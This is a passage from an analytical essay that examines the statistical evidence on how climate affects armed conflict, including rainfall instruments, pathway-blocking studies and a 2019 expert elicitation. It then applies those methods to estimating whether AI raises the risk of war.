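The full model, which includes growth in two years, gives a coefficient of −2.55 for the earlier year. A fall of 5 percentage points in growth would therefore raise the probability of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of nearly half.

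This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies an increase of anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. Rain was a fairly weak predictor of growth, with an F-statistic (a measure of the instrument's strength) of 4.5, when economists usually want at least 10. This matters because the estimate is calculated by dividing by rain's effect on growth, which is small and not known precisely. If 10% more rain really added only 0.3 points of growth, the same data would imply an effect of about −4.

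The assumption that rain acts only through growth is a bigger problem. It sets every term except one in the sum over pathways to zero. Suppose rain also makes it harder for armies to move and fight, and this accounts for half of the 1.22 points. The true effect of growth would then be half the estimate, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

Miguel's team considered several ways rain could affect conflict other than through economic growth. Floods could help rebels by destroying roads, but then rain would increase conflict, and the true effect of growth would be even larger than the team estimated. They found no significant relationship between rain and the extent of usable roads, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Dry years might also be hot, and heat might make people angrier, but they should have time to calm down in the year between the rain and the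 conflict. The team acknowledged that it couldn't definitively rule out other pathways, but thought they were probably minor.

But ten years later, Miguel wrote with Burke and Hsiang that the assumption "becomes increasingly hard to justify", because researchers had by then linked the weather to health and migration as well as farm income. Their review focused on the total effect instead.

### Ciccone's objection

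As described earlier, Ciccone objected to the team's use of year-to-year changes in rainfall. He shows that this choice can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose the chance of conflict depends on the logarithm of rainfall this year, last year and the year before, with effects $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If each year's rain is independent of the others, a regression on changes in rainfall gives last year's change a coefficient of

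$\dfrac{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 2\alpha_2}{3}$

If the effects of rain on the risk of conflict are 0.03 in the same year, 0.03 a year later and 0.12 two years later, more rain always raises the risk. But if rainfall is independent from year to year, a regression on annual changes in rainfall gives a coefficient of −0.06 on the previous year's change, so a researcher would conclude that rain reduces the risk. Ciccone also extended the data to 2009 and found no robust link between rain and civil conflict.

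Miguel and Satyanath, who co-wrote the original study, replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011). They used the level of rainfall instead of its change and still found that higher growth meant less conflict. The effect fell from about 2.6 to 1.9 points of conflict per point of growth, with a p-value of 0.053. They also defended using changes, arguing that people often react strongly to becoming worse off. In their data, rainfall one year earlier and two years earlier had almost exactly opposite effects (−0.115 and +0.110), as expected if conflict depends on the change in rainfall.

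This reply gives the original finding only weak support. Both of those coefficients have standard errors of nearly 0.08, so they are also compatible with Ciccone's account. The instrument, which was already weak, also became weaker, with an F-statistic of 3.3.

Miguel and Satyanath better explain why the link between rain and conflict is missing in later data. After 1999, rain no longer predicted economic growth in Africa, possibly because other industries were growing quickly. If rain affects conflict through incomes, it should stop affecting conflict once it stops affecting incomes. The later data are therefore consistent with the income mechanism, although the link could also have disappeared because the datasets were revised. The old and new versions of the conflict data had a correlation of only 0.85, even though they should have recorded the same events.

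### Blocking a pathway

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel recommend deliberately looking for changes that cut the link between weather and income. If the effect of weather on conflict then shrinks, income was probably part of the mechanism, and if the effect stays the same, income probably wasn't important. The change should be unrelated to the weather and to other differences between the places being compared.

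Evidence from India's employment guarantee comes close to identifying a mechanism. The programme offers rural households 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage, so a family can still earn money when the monsoon fails. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, found that the programme removed the link between farm productivity shocks and conflict, and that conflict stayed lower. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* gives Fetzer's estimate of the reduction as 30% to 50%, starting about two years after the programme began.

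Fetzer's finding that the link between drought and violence weakened supports the income mechanism. The 30% to 50% figure isn't evidence about the mechanism, because a programme can reduce violence without weakening that link. Suppose a district has 10 attacks in a wet year and 16 in a dry one. If the programme reduces these to 6 and 12, drought still adds 6 attacks. If it reduces them to 10 and 10, drought no longer adds any.

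However, the government didn't choose the districts for the programme at random, so other changes in those districts might have contributed. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel also describe a study by Lakshmi Iyer and Petia Topalova, who found that the same programme barely changed the effect of rain on violence between individuals. The results might differ because income matters more for rebellion than for crime, or because the two studies measured the weather differently.

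Irrigation blocks the pathway earlier, by protecting the harvest from drought. Burke and colleagues report that in Indonesia, which Gatti, Baylis and Crost studied, irrigation substantially weakened the link between rainfall and conflict. Irrigation doesn't stop rain from washing out roads or hot weather from making people angry, so this is fairly good evidence that rainfall affects conflict through income. Burke and colleagues cite a similar result from China between 1470 and 1900, where droughts caused fewer peasant revolts after farmers adopted the drought-resistant sweet potato than before.

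But Heather Sarsons found that in Indian districts with dams, wages depended less on rainfall, while riots between Hindus and Muslims depended on it just as much as elsewhere. This suggests that rain affects riots mainly through something other than wages. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel call the result inconclusive, because rain could still change food prices or the number of hours people work, and districts with dams may differ in other ways.

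The most precise numbers come from Mexico, where the Progresa programme supplied about a quarter of poor rural households' income. *Can Social Protection Reduce Environmental Damages?* (Garg, McCord and Montfort, 2020) combined daily temperatures with death certificates from more than 77,000 small localities between 1998 and 2012. The risk of a homicide was about 2% higher on a day that was 1°C hotter. By comparing localities that just qualified for the programme with those that narrowly missed out, the paper estimated that the payments removed half to two-thirds of this effect.

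The final version, *Can social protection reduce damages from higher temperatures?* (2025), reported that this protection faded within five years, even though families were still receiving the money. The protection from India's guarantee may have lasted longer because the guarantee works as insurance, with families turning to it when they need work, whereas Progresa paid them every month regardless of the weather. This is only a guess, because the two studies measured very different kinds of violence.

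The Mexican result also shows that an intervention can shrink an effect without blocking the pathway that caused it, so its success doesn't identify that pathway. A hot afternoon can do little to reduce a family's income before a killing that evening, so the payments probably didn't work by replacing income lost to heat. They may instead have made people less sensitive to heat, for example by reducing stress or paying for fans.

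### Where the effect appears

Some studies look for the mechanism by comparing where climate affects conflict most. If drought causes war by making fighting more attractive to poor farmers, higher local income should protect against it. If the problem is a weak government, national income should matter more. *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) examines both kinds of income in Africa from 1989 to 2019. It interprets the protective effect of higher national income, mentioned earlier, as a sign that state capacity is important. But richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a study of a programme that changes income in some places and not in others would provide.

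Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, searched much more broadly. He defined 1,344 specifications by combining eight regions, three types of conflict, and different map-square sizes and time periods, although many had too little data to produce a result. He considered 66 conditions that might change the effect of drought, measuring them a year earlier to avoid the bad-control problem. He also used machine learning to estimate how likely conflict was in each place without a drought.

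The number of deaths that drought caused clearly varied from place to place. The existing risk of conflict helped to explain this variation more often than any other condition. Its interaction with drought was statistically significant in 17.7% of specifications, and no other condition reached 10%. Michelini used a 10% significance threshold, so chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 10%, and even 17.7% isn't very strong evidence.

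The effect was also small. In the median specification, each additional percentage point of existing conflict risk increased drought's effect on deaths by 0.25 percentage points. Drought would therefore change the number of deaths by only about 7.5 percentage points more in a place with a 40% risk of conflict than in one with a 10% risk. In at least a quarter of the specifications, the difference was in the opposite direction.

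In Michelini's paper, existing risk helps explain where drought does more damage. It isn't a step between drought and war, although the title is easy to misread that way. Drought could worsen existing conflicts by impoverishing farmers, weakening the army or driving people from their homes, and the result would look the same in each case.

El Niño offers a better way to separate some of the pathways, because the same warming of the Pacific makes some regions drier and others wetter. Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* (2026) describes a study by Tyler Bagwell, Sylvia Dee and Frederi Viens of more than 500 outbreaks of conflict from 1950 to 2023, which student researchers had mapped from news reports and other sources. They found that conflict was more common during El Niño than during its opposite phase, La Niña, mainly in regions that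 El Niño makes drier. They found no credible relationship in regions where it brings more rain.

This counts against explanations that should apply everywhere, such as a rise in world food prices. It supports some effect of dry weather, but dry regions are often hotter too, so it doesn't show whether the cause is failed harvests or heat making people more aggressive. The risk also didn't keep rising with a region's exposure to El Niño. If lost harvests were the cause, we might expect the worst-affected regions to have the most additional conflict, unless the harm depends on crossing a threshold.

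Bagwell, Dee and Viens found that both phases of the Indian Ocean Dipole, a similar pattern of ocean temperatures, increased the risk of conflict in strongly affected regions, including the Horn of Africa. The two phases tend to bring opposite weather, so drought alone doesn't easily explain the result. Dee suggests that rapid swings between the phases may be disruptive. Researchers could test this by comparing the risk of conflict after sudden changes with the risk during long periods of the same weather.

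### The Syrian drought

The Syrian war that began in 2011 became the best-known example of a conflict linked to climate change. *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought* (Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2015) argued that greenhouse gas emissions had made a drought as severe as the one before the war more than twice as likely. The drought ruined crops and drove farming families into the cities, by some estimates as many as 1.5 million people, and this contributed to the unrest.

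Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) disputed every one of these steps in *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited*, though each sounds reasonable. They found no clear and reliable evidence that human-caused climate change had contributed to the drought. They argued that far fewer people had moved because of the drought than others had claimed, and found no solid evidence that this migration had helped to start the war.

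If the first objection is right, the drought may still have helped to cause the war, but emissions weren't to blame. If only the last is right, emissions may have worsened the drought and the drought may have displaced many people, but this account still doesn't explain the war. Better climate models can't show that displacement led to war. That would take evidence about the migrants, such as whether the early protests began where they had settled and whether they took part.

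Even if the proposed chain is wrong, the drought could have contributed to the war in another way, for instance by raising food prices. Selby's team showed that the evidence for one mechanism was poor, not that the drought had no effect overall. Studying a single war can't establish the total effect, because nobody can observe Syria in 2011 without the drought.

### A test for false information in a crisis

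Researchers could use a pathway-blocking design to test one route from AI to war, in which a forged recording convinces leaders that a rival has attacked or is about to. The obvious way to block this route is a secure line between the two governments, with a digital signature on every official message, so that leaders can quickly check whether a recording is genuine.

Comparing governments that have a secure line with those that don't would raise the same problem as with India's employment guarantee, since governments that agree to install one may already be more careful. Real crises are also rare. A wargame would be more practical. Researchers could randomly give half of the teams a forged recording and, in a separate random draw, give half of all the teams a secure line.

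Suppose that without the line, 20% of teams escalate when there is no forgery and 35% when there is one. If the line lowers the rate with a forgery to 22% and leaves the rate without one at 20%, it has removed 13 of the 15 percentage points that the forgery added. If it lowers both rates by 13 points, teams escalate less often in both cases, but the forgery still adds 15 points.

Such an experiment would need about 330 teams in each of the four groups, or more than 1,300 in total, to reliably detect a 13-point difference. Lamparth and colleagues' wargame had 48 teams. Researchers could use fewer than 1,300 if they scored how far each team escalated instead of recording only whether it did.

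The experimenters should also ask the teams whether they believed the recording. If teams with the secure line still thought it was genuine, the line didn't block the pathway, so the experiment didn't test it. The strongest evidence against the pathway would be if teams used the line, correctly concluded that the recording was fake, and still escalated as often as teams without the line. Forgeries would then be dangerous for some reason other than deceiving leaders, and secure lines would do little to help. For example, an angry public might keep demanding retaliation after its leaders had learned the truth.

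## What did the disputing climate experts agree on?

By 2019, ten years of statistical work had not settled how much climate affects armed conflict, or how. A team led from Stanford University questioned eleven experts who disagreed, using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for recording experts' probability judgements and their reasons. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) reports their answers.

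The experts included Marshall Burke and Halvard Buhaug, who had led opposite sides of the dispute over African civil wars, and James Fearon, whose bargaining theory of war came up earlier. They considered only conflict within countries (civil wars, fighting between armed groups and attacks on civilians), so their answers don't apply to wars between states.

### How the panel worked

Each expert read a shared collection of research and then sat for a six- to eight-hour interview. The interviewers asked about extreme possibilities before asking for a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They also asked the experts to imagine that they were wrong and explain how that could be, a technique that Kraan and Mach (2019) call "a comfortable confrontation" in *A new approach to assessing the climate-conflict relationship*.

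The experts then spent two days together, debating and drawing diagrams of how conflict works. Afterwards each could revise their own numbers, and they all wrote the paper with the organisers.

Eight of the eleven experts gave the same answer before and after the debate when asked how likely it was that 4°C of global warming would substantially increase conflict risk. One expert went from 10% to 40% and another from 50% to 33%. The lowest answer rose from 2% to 10%, and the average rose from 24% to 26%. The debate didn't resolve the experts' differences, but it doesn't seem to have pushed them into a false consensus either.

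### What they agreed on

All eleven experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century, and that other causes had mattered much more. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced ran from 3% to 20%. Each expert also gave a range, from a value they thought was almost certainly too low to one they thought was almost certainly too high, and every range included 10%.

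This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because an expert whose best estimate is 3% can include 10% in their range and still think that figure very unlikely. The highest of the experts' best estimates was nearly seven times the lowest.

The experts also drew up a list of 16 drivers of conflict, and each ranked the six that had influenced it most. A first place earned a driver six points and a sixth place one point, so the maximum was 66. These totals come from the individual rankings that Mach and colleagues published:

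| Driver | Points | Experts who ranked it |
|---|---|---|
| Low socioeconomic development | 46 | 11 |
| Low state capability | 33 | 8 |
| Inequality between groups | 31 | 9 |
| Recent history of violent conflict | 31 | 6 |
| Conflict in neighbouring areas | 17 | 7 |
| Economic shocks | 11 | 3 |
| Climate variability or change | 2 | 2 |

Climate came 14th of the 16. When the experts ranked the same drivers by how uncertain their influence was, climate came first.

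The ranking probably understates climate's role, because the experts ranked climate against other drivers that it influences. For example, an expert might attribute a war that followed a failed harvest to an economic shock. The interviewers partly solved this problem by also asking how often climate had changed the risk of conflict through each driver. The three experts who ranked economic shocks thought, on average, that climate had affected the risk in 43% of the conflicts that involved such a shock. For low state capability, the average was 18%. Climate therefore seems to work mainly through drivers that the panel considered less important.

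### "Influenced", "substantially increased" and "caused"

The experts also estimated how often climate had changed the risk of conflict and by how much, and what further warming might do. For the future, they imagined today's societies in a climate 2°C or 4°C warmer than before industrialisation. These are their average answers:

| | Lower risk | Negligible change | Moderate increase | Substantial increase |
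|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts to date | 5% | 77% | 13% | 5% |
| 2°C of warming | 1% | 54% | 32% | 13% |
| 4°C of warming | 2% | 37% | 35% | 26% |

The first row gives shares of past conflicts, and the other two give probabilities of a future change. A "substantial" increase was one with severe and widespread impacts.

These figures are different from the share of wars that climate caused. Suppose 100 countries would each have a 10% chance of civil war if climate had no effect, so we would expect 10 wars. Now suppose climate makes no difference in 77 countries, raises the chance to 12% in 13 and to 20% in 5, and lowers it to 8% in the remaining 5. The split is based on the panel's first row, but the effect sizes are invented.

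Climate has then influenced the risk in 23 countries and substantially increased it in 5. The expected number of wars rises from 10 to 10.66, so about 6% of the wars would not have happened otherwise. This 6% is the attributable fraction, the closest of the three numbers to what people usually mean by "caused". Even in the five countries with a 20% chance of war, half the expected wars would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell which ones.

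The panel's 3–20% isn't an attributable fraction either. Mach and colleagues define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, so climate could influence it by making wars longer or deadlier without starting any. Climate's influence can also reduce risk, and one expert thought it had done so in a quarter of past conflicts.

The 26% figure is the probability of a substantial increase, not its size. If a substantial increase meant twice as much conflict and a moderate change meant a 20% increase or decrease, the panel's answers for 4°C would imply about 33% more conflict on average. If a substantial increase meant 50% more conflict and a moderate change meant 10% in either direction, the same answers would imply 16% more.

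Readers soon confused these quantities. ThinkProgress' *Researchers probe the link between climate change and global conflict* reported that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of armed conflicts, but the estimate was a share of risk. Stanford's own press release, *Does climate change cause armed conflict?*, used "cause" in its headline and said that climate's influence would grow more than fivefold at 4°C. Panel members Cullen Hendrix and John O'Loughlin wrote in New Security Beat's *In Search of Consensus on Climate-Conflict Links* that the risk of climate-related conflict would increase fivefold.

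That ratio comes from dividing 26% by 5%. The 5% is the share of past conflicts in which climate had a large effect, and the 26% is the chance that conflict risk will be much higher than in today's climate. These are different quantities, so their ratio doesn't measure growth in anything. The paper presents the two numbers side by side as a contrast, which makes it easy to mistake the ratio for growth.

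The experts also disagreed more about the future than about the past. Their estimates of the chance of a substantial increase ran from 0% to 15% for conflicts to date, but from 10% to 50% for 4°C of warming. For 4°C, the seven experts with low or very low confidence in their answers gave an average of 17%, while the four with medium or high confidence gave an average of 43%. Those four may have known more or may have been overconfident, but giving them extra weight would raise the overall average well above 26%.

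### Weather, climate and emissions

Mike Hulme, a geographer who had co-written the critique of the claim that climate change helped to cause the Syrian war, responded to the study in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*. He welcomed it but objected that it used "climate" to mean both natural variation and human-caused change. Droughts and El Niño events would happen without any greenhouse gas emissions, so a finding that climate influences conflict doesn't show that human-caused climate change does. He asked which of the two the 5% estimate for past conflicts referred to, and whether the higher figures for a warmer world came from the warming itself or from greater sensitivity to natural variation.

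The paper's definitions answer part of this. Mach and colleagues define "climate" to include natural variability, hazards, trends and long-term change, so the estimates for the past cover all of these together. Hulme also found the baseline for warming unclear, but the paper specifies that warming is measured from preindustrial levels and that the experts compared conflict risk with its level in today's climate. The world had already warmed by about 1°C, so the 2°C scenario meant about one more degree. The experts assumed that societies stayed as they were, so any increase in risk had to come from the changed climate and not from, say, weaker governments.

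His objection still holds for the past. The experts never divided their estimates between natural and human-caused changes, so nobody can use the 5% or the 3–20% to work out how much conflict was due to emissions. Nine of the eleven said in their interviews that short-term variation might have different consequences from long-term change, but the questions didn't ask them to separate the two.

In *Directions for Research on Climate and Conflict* (Mach, Adger and colleagues, 2020), the panel later suggested using event attribution to estimate how much conflict is due to emissions. Event attribution estimates how much more likely emissions made a particular drought or heatwave. If emissions doubled the frequency of a certain kind of drought, about half of the conflict that such droughts cause would be due to emissions.

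Hulme concluded that development, equality and stable institutions would probably reduce conflict much more than cutting emissions would. The panel's ranking only partly supports this, because a major cause of war can be very hard to change. The experts described weak states, for example, as the product of long histories. To compare policies, we would need to know how much each reduces the risk per dollar.

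### What agreement among eleven people proves

The organisers considered about 65 candidates, invited 12 and recruited 11. They deliberately chose people who disagreed about how strongly climate affects conflict, which makes the agreement more informative than agreement among allies. Buhaug, who had once written that climate was "not to blame" for African civil wars, accepted that it had affected some conflicts. Burke accepted that climate was a minor cause compared with poverty or weak government. Neither had to abandon his earlier work, because climate can have a real effect on conflict that is small compared with other causes.

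In other ways the panel was narrow. All its members worked at American or European institutions, and Hendrix and O'Loughlin acknowledge that voices from the Global South were missing. The organisers also favoured researchers who did replicable comparative work. That left little room for Selby's view, in *Positivist climate conflict research*, that the correlations in this literature always rest on arbitrary or untenable assumptions.

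The experts had also read the same studies, so they could share the same errors. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, eleven experts would provide about as much information as two independent ones, by the formula used earlier for overlapping studies. Later reviews agree with the panel, but reviews of the same literature can repeat its errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for example, describes broad scientific agreement that climate shocks on their own have limited influence on conflict in current societies.

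The panel's agreement is therefore good evidence of what leading quantitative researchers believed in 2019, but weaker evidence of how climate affects conflict. Those beliefs may be out of date, because the average effect in the main meta-analysis has fallen a lot since then.

### Has anyone done this for AI?

Nobody appears to have published an elicitation that estimates how much AI changes the risk of war and ranks AI alongside other causes. Several projects come close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, but compares those risks with each other and not with other causes of conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers AI-related catastrophes under slow and rapid progress, but does not isolate those that come through war.

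The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk has a more useful design. The institute asked experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, then for the risk if AI models gained certain abilities. The median rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. An exercise on AI and conflict could pair its questions the same way, because the difference between the answers is the added risk.

### Who should sit on the panel

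A panel on AI and conflict would need historians and political scientists who study war, specialists in nuclear strategy, officers who have worked with military AI, and researchers who test what AI systems can do. It should also have economists who study automation, experts on Chinese and Russian politics, and members from China, India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons. As in the climate study, the organisers should choose people who disagree, including at least one who doubts that AI will advance much further and another who thinks it makes war less likely.

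Invitations alone won't produce a balanced group. Steinert and Ruggeri (2020) found that women, highly cited scholars and specialists in particular regions were less likely to take part in their survey on conflict, mainly because they had limited time. Paying people for a week's work would help. The mix of disciplines can also affect the result. *Expert Survey of Conflict Risk* (Bormann, 2025) asked 210 scholars at German universities about armed conflict between Russia and the European Union, and political scientists gave lower estimates than their colleagues.

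Few people understand both nuclear crises and the latest AI systems, so the AI researchers should begin by describing what the systems in each scenario can do and take questions from the conflict experts. Otherwise, a historian's estimate might mostly reflect a guess about the technology.

### Which drivers and which outcome

The question must define the outcome precisely. Bormann's respondents gave an average probability of 36% for a clash with deaths within five years, but 26% for a war. Some people gave very high answers, which pulled the average for war above the median of 15%. A panel on AI could estimate the chance that two great powers fight a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths between 2027 and 2036, and answer separate questions about civil wars and coups.

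AI could be ranked beside territorial disputes, changes in the balance of power, alliance commitments, nuclear doctrine, nationalism, domestic politics, economic crises and the collapse of arms control. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists other factors, such as poor information, shorter decision times, greater fear of rivals, the spread of dangerous capabilities and weaker norms, but AI could act through all of these. Ranking AI against them would repeat the problem with climate and economic shocks, and could make AI look unimportant because it works through so many channels.

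The organisers should instead ask how much AI raises or lowers the risk through each channel. They should ask for probabilities as well as ranks, since the fifth-ranked driver might add almost as much risk as the first, or almost none. Many answers in the climate study were multiples of 5%, which is too coarse for great power war, where one percentage point could matter a great deal. Experts could answer in chances per thousand.

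### Which world without AI?

The experts could compare the future they expect with one where AI stops improving at its 2026 level. The organisers would also have to explain why it stops. If it stops because the United States and China agree to a halt, experts will reasonably infer that the two countries get along well and give a lower risk of war. The estimated benefit of the halt would then include the benefits of good relations.

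A technical dead end is a better explanation, since it reveals little about politics. It could still cause a financial crash, because companies have invested so much in AI, and a crash might raise the risk of conflict. Experts should therefore give one estimate that includes the crash and one that assumes markets adjust smoothly.

The climate study's assumption that societies stay as they are would not work here, because AI might cause conflict by changing them. Experts should hold fixed only things that AI doesn't change.

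### Keeping "AI" from changing its meaning

Hulme's objection would apply even more strongly to AI. One expert might be thinking of software that guides drones, and another of a system that can do most scientific research. If both say that AI adds two percentage points to the risk of war, their matching estimates don't show that they agree, because they are estimating the effects of different technologies.

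One solution is to separate specialised military AI, such as target recognition and drone navigation, from general-purpose AI, including its use by armies. Each expert would then estimate the risk of war in four worlds. With invented numbers, the answers might look like this:

| | General-purpose AI stays at its 2026 level | General-purpose AI advances |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised military AI stays at its 2026 level | 4.0% | 5.0% |
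| Specialised military AI advances | 4.5% | 6.5% |

This expert thinks military software alone adds 0.5 percentage points, general advances alone add 1, and the two together add 2.5, because each makes the other more dangerous. A single question about "AI" would not have shown the separate effects or their interaction.

"Advances" also needs a checkable definition. METR (2025), which tests AI systems, ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked 8 experts and 10 skilled forecasters for predictions that depended on specific evaluation results. A conflict panel could similarly define military progress by what drones can do without a pilot, and general progress by which research tasks AI can complete alone. Experts should name the system they had in mind when they explain an estimate, so the interviewer can repeat the question if they defend a number for drone software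 by describing superintelligence.

Finally, the panel should make forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether a nuclear power will announce that it uses AI to detect missile launches, or whether troops from two great powers will exchange fire. The climate panel made no such forecasts, so nobody could tell whether its more confident members deserved their confidence. Accurate short-term forecasts wouldn't prove that an expert is right about a war in 2036, but experts whose short-term forecasts are poor should get less weight.

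## Can AI's effect be seen in conflict data?

Researchers would need expert judgement less if records of past conflicts showed AI's effect directly. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2025) reports 61 state-based conflicts in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. AI was spreading rapidly at the same time and may have made conflict more common, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

The same argument would link conflict to global warming. The Joint Research Centre notes that 2024 was also the first year more than 1.5°C warmer than the preindustrial average, but it doesn't treat the two rising trends as evidence that one caused the other. The argument would apply equally well to almost anything else that grew over the past decade, from social media use to government debt.

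### What the counts measure

The figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), and they rose again in 2025. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 state-based conflicts that year. Thirteen of them were wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

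A conflict is state-based if a government fights on at least one side, and it is counted in any year it causes at least 25 battle deaths. A brief border clash can therefore count as much as the war in Ukraine, which caused 62% of the world's battle deaths in 2025.

The total also covers every active conflict, including those that began decades ago, so it can rise without any increase in new ones. If ten conflicts start each year and last five years on average, about 50 will be active at any time. If the average rises to six years, the total will climb to about 60.

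Some of the increase comes from more groups fighting the same governments. Rustad (2026) points out in *Conflict Trends* that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, just 16 of which had a single conflict. Myanmar alone had five civil conflicts. Rustad also describes 65 as six more than in any earlier year, which would make the previous record 59, not 61. UCDP presumably revised its earlier figures, and a revision of two conflicts is half the apparent rise from 61 to 65.

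The timing doesn't fit recent AI very well either. Battle deaths over the five years to 2025 exceeded those of the previous twenty years combined, but the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine both began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Older kinds of AI, such as the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, could still have contributed.

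The data also have more obvious explanations than AI. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) reports that states now support armed groups in other countries more often. The Peace Research Institute Oslo sees a broad deterioration in international security, with the number of state-based conflicts at its highest ever in the Middle East and its highest since the mid-1990s in Asia. AI may have added to these problems, but the totals don't show whether it did.

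### Why AI is harder to study than the weather

Climate researchers can compare hot and cool years in the same country because weather varies almost at random. Even so, they got different answers when they made different modelling choices. Researchers studying AI have no similar random variation to use in their comparisons.

New AI systems reach most countries at about the same time, which makes their effect on conflict hard to isolate. If a chatbot launched everywhere in one week, the year fixed effects that many climate studies use would remove its effect. Without those fixed effects, researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of everything else that happened that year.

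Countries do differ in how much military AI they have, but governments that expect a war are more likely to buy it. Imagine 100 countries, of which ten face a serious threat and have a 20% chance of war each year, while the other 90 have a 1% chance. Eight of the threatened countries buy military AI, and so do nine of the others. Now assume that AI has no effect on war at all:

| | Countries | Expected wars per year | Chance of war |
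|---|---|---|---|
| Have military AI | 17 | 1.69 | 9.9% |
| Don't have it | 83 | 1.21 | 1.5% |

Countries with military AI are nearly seven times as likely to go to war as countries without it, but only because the threat of war led them to buy it.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases then reduced later unrest. A researcher who looked at a single year might find the most facial recognition in the most restless places and conclude that it causes unrest, which is the opposite of what the paper found. Beraja's team could work out the order of events because it had unusually rich data, covering 9,267 incidents of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

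The record is also very short. Language models have been in wide use for only about four years, and they changed so much between 2022 and 2026 that even the data from those years don't measure the effect of a single technology.

### How many years of data would it take?

Wars between states are so rare that a real increase could go unnoticed for centuries. Suppose an average of 0.5 such wars would start each year without AI, and AI raises the average to 0.6. Over ten years we would expect six wars instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

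If wars start independently of each other, the number of years needed to detect the change is

$T = \dfrac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\lambda_0} + z_\beta\sqrt{\lambda_1}\right)^2}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)^2}$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the old rate and $\lambda_1$ the new one. Setting $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase (statisticians call this 80% power). With rates of 0.5 and 0.6,

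$T = \dfrac{(1.96 \times 0.707 + 0.84 \times 0.775)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 415 \text{ years}$

By then we would expect about 249 wars instead of 208.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that we know the old rate exactly. Eighty years of records at 0.5 wars a year would contain about 40 wars, which leaves a standard error of 0.08 wars a year on the old rate, almost as large as the increase we are looking for. We would therefore detect the increase only about 24% of the time, even with an endless record of the AI era.

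More frequent events would help a great deal. Political scientists also study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, usually without going to war. The time required is inversely proportional to how often the event happens:

| AI's effect on the rate | 0.5 events a year | 5 events a year | 20 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% increase | 1,616 years | 162 years | 40 years |
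| 20% increase | 415 years | 42 years | 10 years |
| 50% increase | 72 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| 100% increase | 20 years | 2 years | 6 months |

If there are 20 disputes a year, a 20% increase becomes detectable in about ten years. But disputes are not independent, because one crisis often produces several. For example, three of the international conflicts in 2025 involved Israel. If clustering makes the variance of the yearly count three times as large as in the formula, detecting the same increase takes 31 years.

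Wars also needn't increase in proportion to disputes. Suppose there are 20 disputes a year and 2.5% become wars, an average of 0.5 wars a year. If AI raises the number of disputes to 24 but only 2% become wars, the average falls to 0.48. This could happen if states sent drones on risky missions instead of pilots. They might provoke each other more often, but a government that loses a drone has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a pilot.

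The table covers only whether researchers could detect a change, and they would still have to find its cause. The recent rise in conflicts between states is an example. If two a year were normal and conflicts were independent, a year with eight or more would happen about once in 900 years. Even allowing for clustering, something has probably changed, but researchers can't tell what from the count alone.

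### Measuring exposure to AI

To find the cause, researchers would need to compare places with more and less AI, so they need a measure of each place's exposure.

Drone purchases are relatively easy to count. Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* uses a new dataset in which African purchases rise every year from 2015 and especially fast after 2020. Nigeria made 18 purchases, Algeria 15 and Ethiopia 12. But the count covers mostly large military drones and leaves out thousands of cheap ones. A drone also isn't necessarily an AI system, since a person may fly it remotely throughout its mission.

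Counting drone attacks instead would make the argument circular. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that 91 non-state groups launched drone attacks in 2023, up from six in 2018. A group has to be fighting before it can launch an attack, so attack counts would correlate with conflict even if drones had no effect on conflict.

Researchers could record which armed forces have adopted AI, and when. *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) did this for armed drones, tracking which countries pursued them and which obtained them from 1994 to 2019. Security threats made countries more likely to seek drones, and after 2010 non-democracies became more likely to seek them than democracies. A study of drones and war would therefore have to separate the effect of the drones from the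 effects of threats and non-democratic government. Software is harder to track than aircraft because satellites can't photograph it and armies can install it quickly. Governments may also exaggerate their AI capabilities to frighten rivals, or hide them to surprise rivals.

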